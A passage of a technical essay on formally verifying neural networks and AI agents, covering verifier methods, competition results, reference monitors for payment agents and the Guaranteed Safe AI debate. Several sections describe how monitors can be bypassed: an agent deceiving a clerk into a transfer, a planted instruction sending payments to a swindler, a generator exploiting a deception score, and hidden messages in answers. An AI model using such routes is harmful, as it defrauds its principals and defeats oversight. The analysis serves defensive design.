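Suppose the goal is to prove that y ≤ 1.5. As with a policy, an SMT solver can search for a counterexample:

```
(declare-const x Real)
(declare-const y Real)
(define-fun relu ((z Real)) Real (ite (>= z 0.0) z 0.0))

(assert (and (<= 0.0 x) (<= x 2.0)))
(assert (= y (- (relu x) (relu (- x 1.0)))))
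(assert (> y 1.5))
(check-sat)
```

The `ite` expression means "if, then, else". The solver returns unsat, so no input in the range gives an output above 1.5.

Interval arithmetic takes less computation. It keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each quantity. Here relu(x) lies between 0 and 2. Since x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, relu(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. The output therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove y ≤ 1.5. An output of 2 would require x = 2 in the first unit and x ≤ 1 in the second, which is impossible because both units receive the same x, but interval arithmetic does not keep track of that.

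Splitting at x = 1, where the second unit switches on, gives the exact answer:

- If x ≤ 1, the second unit is inactive, so y = x, which is at most 1.
- If x ≥ 1, both units are active, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

The output therefore never exceeds 1. The split would not prove this without the linear formulas, because for x between 1 and 2, interval arithmetic still allows relu(x) = 2 and relu(x − 1) = 0 at the same time, which would give y = 2.

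### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

A network with n ReLU units can have up to 2ⁿ cases, so checking them all soon becomes impossible. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that a verifier can often avoid checking most of them. They studied a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its developers had tried replacing a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to either side.

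Reluplex extends the simplex method for solving linear constraints. It assigns values to all the variables, then repairs those that break a constraint. A unit's output may temporarily disagree with its input, and Reluplex splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. Reluplex answered all eight simple test queries, the slowest in 93 seconds, while Z3 and another general-purpose solver answered none of them with a limit of four hours per query.

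Katz and colleagues then checked ten properties that an aviation authority might care about. They proved for 42 networks that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. For another property, Reluplex found an input on which a network's advice was inconsistent with the lookup table, a fault that retraining was meant to remove. A third property failed in 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers judged the behaviour acceptable, so the specification was too strict. Checking the hardest property took about 110 hours over 41 networks and timed out on four more.

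Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, because one can run the network on it. But finding one is at least as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true/false values that satisfy a list of clauses with three alternatives each. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU unit can evaluate a clause with alternatives a, b and c:

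1 − relu(1 − a − b − c)

The result for each clause is 1 if at least one of its alternatives is true, and 0 otherwise. A negated variable a enters as 1 − a. Extra units force each input to be close to 0 or 1. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, and the sum can reach n only if some assignment satisfies them all. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT problem, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for those.

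### Bound propagation with branch and bound

The best current verifiers begin with bounds and split into cases only where necessary. Their bounds are linear formulas in the input, so they keep track of the shared x that interval arithmetic loses. The leading tool is α,β-CROWN, which a team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign develops with other groups. The α and β are two sets of adjustable numbers, and the small network above illustrates both.

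For x between 0 and 2 the first unit is always active, so y = x − relu(x − 1). An upper bound on y requires a lower bound on relu(x − 1). For any slope α between 0 and 1, relu(z) is at least αz, and so

y ≤ x − α(x − 1)

With α = 0, the right-hand side is x, which can be as large as 2. With α = 1/2, it is x/2 + 1/2, which is at most 1.5, and this proves the goal. With α = 1, it is exactly 1. Since every slope in this range gives a correct bound, the program can search for a good one by trial and adjustment without risking a false proof.

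In a larger network, even the best slopes may leave the bound too loose. The program then branches on a unit that could be either active or inactive. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) explains how the bounds can take the branch into account without a separate solver for linear constraints. In the branch where the second unit is inactive, y = x. The program must now use the fact that x < 1 in this branch, because the original range still allows x = 2. It adds a multiple β of 1 − x, which is positive here:

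y ≤ x + β(1 − x)

The bound is 2 when β = 0 and 1 when β = 1. Any β of at least zero gives a correct bound, so the program can adjust β in the same way as α. A graphics processor can do this for many branches at once.

The verifier discards each branch whose bound proves the property and splits the others again. This branch-and-bound search ends when no branches remain, when the verifier finds a counterexample or when time runs out. A unit that stays active, or stays inactive, over the whole input range needs no split, so the difficulty depends heavily on the number of undecided units. For example, a tool called Relusplitter makes a network harder to verify by rewriting it into an equivalent one with more undecided units.

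### What current tools can verify

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, compares these verifiers. Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up, vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, solved 3,108. A deliberately simple tool that looks for a counterexample and then computes bounds without branching solved 1,551 (46%).

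The 94% does not mean that 94% of networks are verifiable. Researchers propose problems that they expect to be useful tests, often after removing the easy ones, and small sentence classifiers account for almost a third of the total. Results for individual benchmarks are more informative. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, give these figures for α,β-CROWN:

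| Networks | Parameters in each | What the verifier tries to prove | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Conditions on the advice, for ranges of positions and speeds | 186 of 186 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Small pixel changes don't alter the label | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | The same | 175 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The same | 129 of 200 |
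| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The same | 125 of 200 |

Each ACAS Xu problem had a limit of 116 seconds, and the set included the property on which Reluplex had timed out completely. Network size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, since the tool solved every problem for the largest network and had the most trouble with some of the smallest. Some of the VGG16 problems change only one pixel. The transformer problems allow every pixel to change, and their proposers had removed any problems that were easy to prove or refute. Transformers also use attention, which multiplies computed values and is harder to bound than a ReLU. The benchmark's transformers have only two or three layers.

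The property in the last four rows is local robustness. The verifier starts from one image, lets every chosen pixel vary by up to a small amount ε, and tries to prove that the label stays the same. A successful proof covers infinitely many images, but all of them are close to the original, so a new photograph needs its own proof.

Ladner and colleagues describe classifiers trained to make such proofs easier. One was correct on 83.5% of test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN proved that the classification would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to 2/255 of its range. Another 6.6% of the checks timed out after 1,000 seconds. A network with the same design, checked for changes of up to 8/255, was much less accurate, with 57.2% of the images classified correctly and 35.5% provably so.

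The 2026 competition also introduced a specification format that can refer to several networks, or to several runs of the same one. It can express properties such as monotonicity, which means a larger input never gives a smaller output. Unlike a reference monitor, a verifier can compare two runs because it has the whole function.

### Why this doesn't prove that an agent is honest

One of the competition's benchmarks, safeNLP, is closer to chatbot behaviour. It covers questions such as "Are you a robot?", which a chatbot may have a legal duty to answer truthfully, and risky medical questions. Each example sentence has generated variants with typing errors, changed words and new phrasing. A language model converted each variant into a list of 30 numbers, called an embedding. The verifier has to take the smallest 30-dimensional box around the embeddings of a sentence's variants and prove that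 a small classifier recognises every point in it as the relevant kind of question.

In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these problems, proving 433 and finding counterexamples to 647. But a counterexample may be a point that corresponds to no actual sentence, and a new way of asking the question may fall outside the box that was checked. The proofs also don't cover the model that produces the embeddings. Even a perfect result would show only that the classifier recognises the question, and the chatbot could still answer it falsely.

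Two obstacles prevent a stronger result, and the first is scale. "The model never proposes a payment above 40 when s = 60" has a precise meaning, because a program can read the amount from the output. Proving it would mean covering every conversation that could lead to the request, for a model with billions of parameters. Ladner and colleagues cite ZonoGPT, a September 2026 proposal aimed at large GPT models, but none of the benchmarks they describe involves a model that writes text.

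The second obstacle, which would remain even with unlimited computing power, is that nobody has a formal definition of deception or harm. Proving that an agent will not deceive its user would require a formula that is true of exactly the deceptive outputs. But "Your payment has gone through" may be honest in one conversation and a lie in another, depending on what the bank did and what the agent had learned about it. Whether a plan is harmless likewise depends on its effects in the world. The tokens of a message or the pixels of an image don't determine either property.

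A second network could replace the missing definition. A VNN-COMP benchmark does this for a network that generates pictures of a vehicle at a requested distance. No formula defines how far away a vehicle in a picture looks, so the benchmark connects the generator to another network that estimates the distance. The verifier then proves that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. If the second network estimates the distance wrongly, the proof is still valid, but the vehicle appears at the wrong distance. A proof that a "deception score" stays low would have the same weakness, and a generator trained to lower that score might learn to exploit the scoring network's errors.

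### Real numbers and floating-point programs

Most verification methods reason about real numbers, but a deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of each operation. With 32-bit numbers, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the representable numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart. Doing the subtraction first, as in (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1, gives 1. Different processors may add the terms of a weighted sum in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different outputs on two machines.

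Kaulen and colleagues encountered this in the 2025 competition, when some counterexamples broke a property on one machine but not on another. In 2026 the organisers fixed the software that replays counterexamples and required every input to meet the specification exactly. If the output misses the violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't overturn another tool's proof.

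A safety margin can allow for rounding error. The real-number proof for the small network gives y ≤ 1, so the weaker claim y ≤ 1.5 still holds if rounding changes y by at most 0.5. Someone still has to bound the error of the program that actually runs. Rounding can also affect the verifier. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues didn't guarantee that its answers were sound.

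Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. In 2025, a benchmark called SoundnessBench contained 50 false properties with well-hidden counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which finished second overall, reported 12 of them as proved, and CORA reported 18. The organisers hope eventually to require a checkable proof for every property a tool reports as proved.

Lean can check this kind of evidence. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) defines networks in Lean and interprets each definition in several ways, as real numbers for proofs, 32-bit numbers for execution, and intervals or linear formulas for bounds. An outside tool such as α,β-CROWN can search for the bounds, and Lean checks the certificate against the network's definition. For the small network, the slope α = 1/2 would serve as a certificate, since a checker only has to confirm that x/2 + 1/2 is at most 1.5 when x is at most 2.

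Developers usually export a network to another format before they verify it. The export may change how the network pads an image or leave out a branch of the program, in which case the proof applies to a different function from the one in use. TorchLean also addresses this mismatch, by starting execution and verification from the same definition. However, fast execution still relies on GPU code outside Lean, which George and colleagues explicitly treat as unverified.

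### Checking a controller together with a physical system

The ACAS Xu proofs concern one piece of advice at a time. They don't show that two aircraft stay apart if a pilot or autopilot keeps following the advice. Closed-loop verification addresses this by including equations for the physical system. If x is the state of the system, N is the network that controls it and f describes the physics, each step is

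x′ = f(x, N(x))

This formula plays the same role as Next in a TLA+ specification, and the proof again needs something that every step preserves.

Kaulen and colleagues report a result for a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane and whose state is described by six numbers. A small network controls the drone, and a second learned function, V, assigns a number to each state. V should fall at every step as the drone approaches its target, which would make it a Lyapunov function. If V falls from every state where V is below some level c, a drone that starts in that region can't leave it, so "V < c" is an inductive invariant.

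The benchmark has 80 specifications, each covering the states where V lies between two chosen levels, and its networks have only 275 parameters in total. α,β-CROWN proved 68 of the specifications and found counterexamples to the other 12, so the proofs don't establish stability in all the tested regions.

They also depend on f, which in this benchmark is itself a small ReLU network, trained to approximate a drone's equations so that the verifier has only ReLU units to handle. Extending the guarantee to a real drone would require bounding the approximation error and including wind, sensor noise and delays in f. As with shields, the method fails for an agent that works through email and a shell, because nobody can write down a usable f.

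## How far proofs about actions reach towards safe behaviour

A proof about a reference monitor needs no equations describing how email or a shell behaves, because it covers only the requests the monitor receives and the answers it gives. The proof therefore guarantees that no forbidden transition occurs only if every consequential action passes through the monitor and the adapter reports the state of the world accurately. If the rule also covers the harm that people care about, the agent's actions will not cause that harm.

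A proof assistant can check the reasoning from these conditions to the conclusion. Proofs about kernels and sandboxes can support part of the claim that no action bypasses the monitor. But some of the conditions concern clerks, contracts and bank records, and nobody can prove those formally.

### Failures that leave every proof intact

An agent can move money without a payment tool if it can write to somebody who has one. For example, it could tell a clerk that the finance director has approved an urgent transfer. If the clerk then makes the transfer by hand, no payment request reaches the monitor. Text-only attacks got past LEANGUARD in the same way. Sending the agent's messages through the monitor closes the gap in coverage, but the monitor then needs a rule to tell false messages from true ones.

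An adapter can work correctly and still supply false information. For example, it may accurately read a supplier's account number from the company's database after a clerk changed that number because of a forged email. The monitor then finds that the request matches the database and allows the payment.

Actions that are each permitted can together cause harm. Suppose an agent is allowed to report a department's average salary but never an individual salary. It reports an average of 50 for ten people and, after an eleventh joins, an average of 51. Neither report breaks the rule, but anyone with both can work out that the newcomer earns 11 × 51 − 10 × 50 = 61. A rule about the history of reports could block the second one, but only if someone has anticipated this inference.

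An action can also have effects that the rule's author did not foresee. Suppose a company pays a software supplier 5 units and, under their contract, this payment also renews the service for another year at 1,200. The specification correctly gives the effect of the payment as s′ = s + 5, and the daily limit holds, but the company has committed itself to spending twelve times that limit.

### The right amount to the wrong recipient

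In the payments example, a single planted instruction can make the agent pay 10 units to a swindler's account four times in a row, starting at s = 60. The monitor checks 60 + 10, 70 + 10, 80 + 10 and 90 + 10 against the limit and allows all four payments. The invariant s ≤ 100 and every theorem about the monitor hold throughout. After midnight, the agent can lose another 100 units.

The limit is still useful because it caps the loss at 40 units today and 100 on each later day until somebody notices. Without it, the agent could have emptied the account in one transfer.

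Protecting the recipient requires a second argument. Let the action be pay(x, a), where a is the receiving account, with the precondition

s + x ≤ 100 ∧ a ∈ Approved

The new invariant is that every payment in the log went to an account that was on the approved list at the time. This is as easy to prove as the spending limit. But if the agent can add accounts to the list while it processes invoices, a swindler can use a forged invoice to get onto it. If only an employee can add accounts, the swindler has to deceive the employee. The company can also require a purchase order and a delivery note for each payment, but a swindler who delivers a box of worthless parts can still get a true delivery note.

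Each repair makes fraud harder and has a simple proof. But the formulas refer to lists, orders and notes, not to fraud, so a person has to judge whether a matching set of records means that the company owes the money.

### Provably safe systems and Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want the proof to cover the outcome as well as the action. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with the full range of human abilities. They argue that its computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions, so blocking those actions is enough. However intelligent a system is, they write, "it cannot prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is provably impossible". They would therefore require even an inscrutable AI to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. This applies Necula and Lee's proof-carrying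 code on a much larger scale, to drones, data centres and machines that synthesise DNA. They call this approach the only path that guarantees controlled AGI.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a more detailed and more cautious version with three components. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. The world model makes it possible to prove claims about outcomes. Without one, a proof can show that the agent sent pay(10, a), but not that the money reached somebody who was owed it.

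Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Bottom of the scale | Level 3 or 4 | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | No model; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | 3: probabilistic causal models that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification covers every possible world |
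| Safety specification (0–7) | No specification | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything that people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failure | 10: a sound bound on failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They consider level 8 the minimum for a verifier that gives strong guarantees. A formal proof of any length reaches level 9. The payments monitor reaches that level, and arguably earns the top grade for its world model too, because "the monitor releases at most 100 units a day" holds whatever the rest of the world does. Its specification is only at level 3. The two high grades depend on this low one, because if the specification mentioned the rightful recipient, the proof would need a model of who is owed what.

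A footnote in the paper shows how a guarantee weakens over time. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and somebody proves that the AI meets the specification for n steps relative to that model. The real system then meets it with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest guarantees that cover short periods, with verification repeated after each one. They also want software that compares observations with the world model's predictions and switches to a trustworthy backup controller when the two diverge.

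The backup can make the proof easier. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) describes a verifier that only has to show, a couple of steps ahead, that the backup could still bring the system to safety, rather than prove that the advanced controller is safe indefinitely. The states that pass this check resemble the winning states of a shield, and identifying them also requires a model of what the environment can do.

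### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The main public attempt to build such a system is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple set it up, and Nora Ammann, who also contributed to the position paper, has since become its director. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that would verify a powerful AI's outputs, and to demonstrate it in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. In April 2025 the University of Oxford (2025) announced that nine teams had received funding for such applications.

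ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. In November it cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised machine-learning capabilities for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models would soon have many of these capabilities anyway. ARIA then cancelled the second round of applications to physical systems. Ammann (2026) writes in the programme thesis *Safeguarded AI* that ARIA also changed the plan because timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers had become less likely.

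The £18 million went to an open-source toolkit that lets many AI agents write formal models and proofs. The applications are now in cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects sharing £22 million, with targets including the containment of AI agents and the code on Android devices. According to ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, the teams work in eight-week sprints so that they can keep adjusting their goals to what AI can do.

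So far the programme has mostly produced groundwork. ARIA has funded 22 theory projects, many of them on languages for world models and specifications. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of its processes. The toolkit is still in development, and the programme ends in late 2027. The programme has yet to demonstrate a powerful AI working behind a gatekeeper in a hospital or a power grid, and such a demonstration is no longer its main aim.

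In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) proposes using the most powerful neural networks to write verified software instead of deploying them directly. A person writes the specification, and the AI writes the program and the proof. In tests that year, AI systems produced both for 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Tegmark's collaborators are applying the approach to the messaging app Signal. The programme is sensible, but verifying a messaging app is still far from verifying a drone.

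### The objections and the replies

In a reply to critics, Ammann names Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* as the two most substantive critiques. Dickson's is the fuller of the two.

Dickson's central objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the threats are physical. For example, engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself, which a defective transistor could still have ruined. On this view, proofs can at most guarantee something about a rough approximation of the world over a short time.

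Ammann accepts that the guarantee concerns a model and answers that the model need not be exact. It can be a sound over-approximation, which includes everything the real system might do and perhaps more. For example, a model that predicts only that the temperature stays below 50 degrees is enough to prove that a part with a melting point of 80 degrees won't melt. Omohundro adds that every engineering discipline already has precise models of its own field. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on the ARIA programme, points out that a specification can limit the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

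These replies answer the objection that a useful model has to be perfect. The remaining dispute is whether anyone can find over-approximations that are both sound and tight enough to permit useful actions. A model that treats every recipient as a possible swindler is sound, but it would block every payment. Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop that produced the first draft of the position paper, calls the claim that useful over-approximations are feasible "risible". He has bet $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody will build a mechanical lock with a proof that it can't be picked. The first deadline is the end of this year.

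Learning the model from data leaves the dispute open. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes models that agents learn from experience and people can analyse formally, with a measured error. But in *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of 163 works, Yu warns that accurate predictions alone don't establish safety, because an error in an observation or in memory can spread into decisions and persist through later updates. If the learned model is a large neural network, the limits of network verification also apply.

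The two sides have argued most concretely about DNA synthesis. Dickson contends that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require physically simulating a human body over years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Ammann replies that showing a virus can't infect people doesn't require such a simulation. It would be enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. She grants that this would also rule out some helpful gene therapies and that it is beyond current capabilities. Even if it worked, it would cover only infection, and a sequence that codes for a toxin can be dangerous without infecting anybody.

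Omohundro gives a simpler answer in a comment on Ammann's article. He and Tegmark meant that a biosafety board, rather than a program, would decide which sequences are permitted, and the proof would establish that the machine can't make any others. The proposal is much more plausible in this form, and the property to be proved is an action invariant of the same form as a ∈ Approved. The proof doesn't cover the biology, which is the board's responsibility.

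The measurement objection is that even a perfect model needs data on the starting state. Dickson cites a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, which took up 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues also acknowledge that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone can't supply. Ammann again replies that bounds can replace exact values. This is right for many machines. For example, a crane's controller needs an upper limit on the load, not its exact weight. But someone still has to measure that limit, and a faulty scale would make it wrong.

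Harm is harder to bound than weight because nobody has formally defined it. Dalrymple and colleagues consider forbidding a chatbot only from giving advice that it *believes* to be harmful, but this would require a reliable way to read a network's beliefs. A capable system can learn to exploit an easily measured substitute for harm, just as it can a deception score. Dalrymple and colleagues prefer remedies such as narrower specifications for particular uses, and Ammann similarly proposes specifying which states a system must not enter. She concedes that this approach is unpromising for chatbots because natural language is too open-ended.

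Ammann suggests a way to limit the messages an AI could hide in its answers. The verifier could require a proof that an answer is correct and that no other answer is. The AI can then either give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit. This would work for listing a number's prime factors in increasing order, but not for writing a letter to a customer, which has many acceptable wordings.

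Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a given machine is the one the proof describes. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. Her programme thesis still lists the question among the open problems, since a regulator needs good reason to believe that a proof applies to the system under review.

Hatfield-Dodds raises a different objection, that monitoring a system for surprises would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. But the guarantee depends on conditions, and monitoring checks whether they still hold. His criticism of the word "guaranteed" is fair, because it suggests more than the definition provides.

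### What cheaper proofs change

AI has greatly weakened the old objection that formal verification costs too much, as Anthropic and Theorem's proofs show. Tegmark and Omohundro correctly predicted in 2023 that automated theorem proving was about to be transformed.

Dickson had already granted that AI would probably help with proofs, but he doubted it would help nearly as much with models and specifications. The record on those is mixed. When the environment is software, an AI can read the code, write a model and compare it with real logs, as Specula does. A human cell has no source code, so modelling it depends on slow experiments. AI may speed up that research too, but longer proofs can't replace it because they add no facts about cells.

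Making proofs easier to produce does not resolve whether a formal specification captures what people mean by safe behaviour. Ammann's thesis acknowledges that as proof search scales up, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand and audit. Part of the ARIA programme therefore focuses on tools that show reviewers edge cases and hidden assumptions.

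### Three domains compared

| Domain | What a proof can establish | What it has to assume | Harm it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital transactions | Limits, permitted recipients, order of steps, single use of an approval | True records and no other route to the money | Fraud with matching paperwork |
| Robot in a bounded workspace | Limits on speed, position and distance from people, relative to a physical model | Working sensors and brakes, and a limit on how fast people move | Events outside the model, such as a dropped load |
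| Open-ended advice | Who receives a message and whether a required approval exists | A reviewer who judges correctly | False or damaging content |

Formal specification and proof tools suit digital transactions best because the action and much of its environment are already data. A bank's ledger defines each balance, so a proof about the ledger is close to a proof about the money. The proof still guarantees only properties of the transfer, not the reason for making it.

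A safety proof for a robot in a fenced area needs a physical model, but a crude one may be enough. Suppose a robot arm moves at up to 1 metre per second and needs half a second to detect a person and stop, and people walk at no more than 2 metres per second. The gap between them closes by at most (1 + 2) × 0.5 = 1.5 metres before the arm stops. If the arm always begins to stop while the person is more than 1.5 metres away, it can't hit anyone while it is moving. This calculation doesn't depend on why people walk where they do. It fails if somebody runs at 5 metres per second, which would require 3 metres. An engineer can choose the larger distance, which would interrupt the robot more often, or keep runners out with a gate.

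Some useful physical models have no certified error bound. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot trained in a simulation where its designers represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but nobody had certified its error. That is acceptable for a robot that plays table tennis but wouldn't be for one that performs surgery.

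For open-ended advice, the available proofs cover the delivery of a message, not its content. A pharmacy could narrow the domain by limiting its agent to 40 answers written by a pharmacist. The monitor can then enforce the rule that every message about dosage is on the list, but it can't check whether the chosen answer is right for a patient who forgot to mention another medicine.
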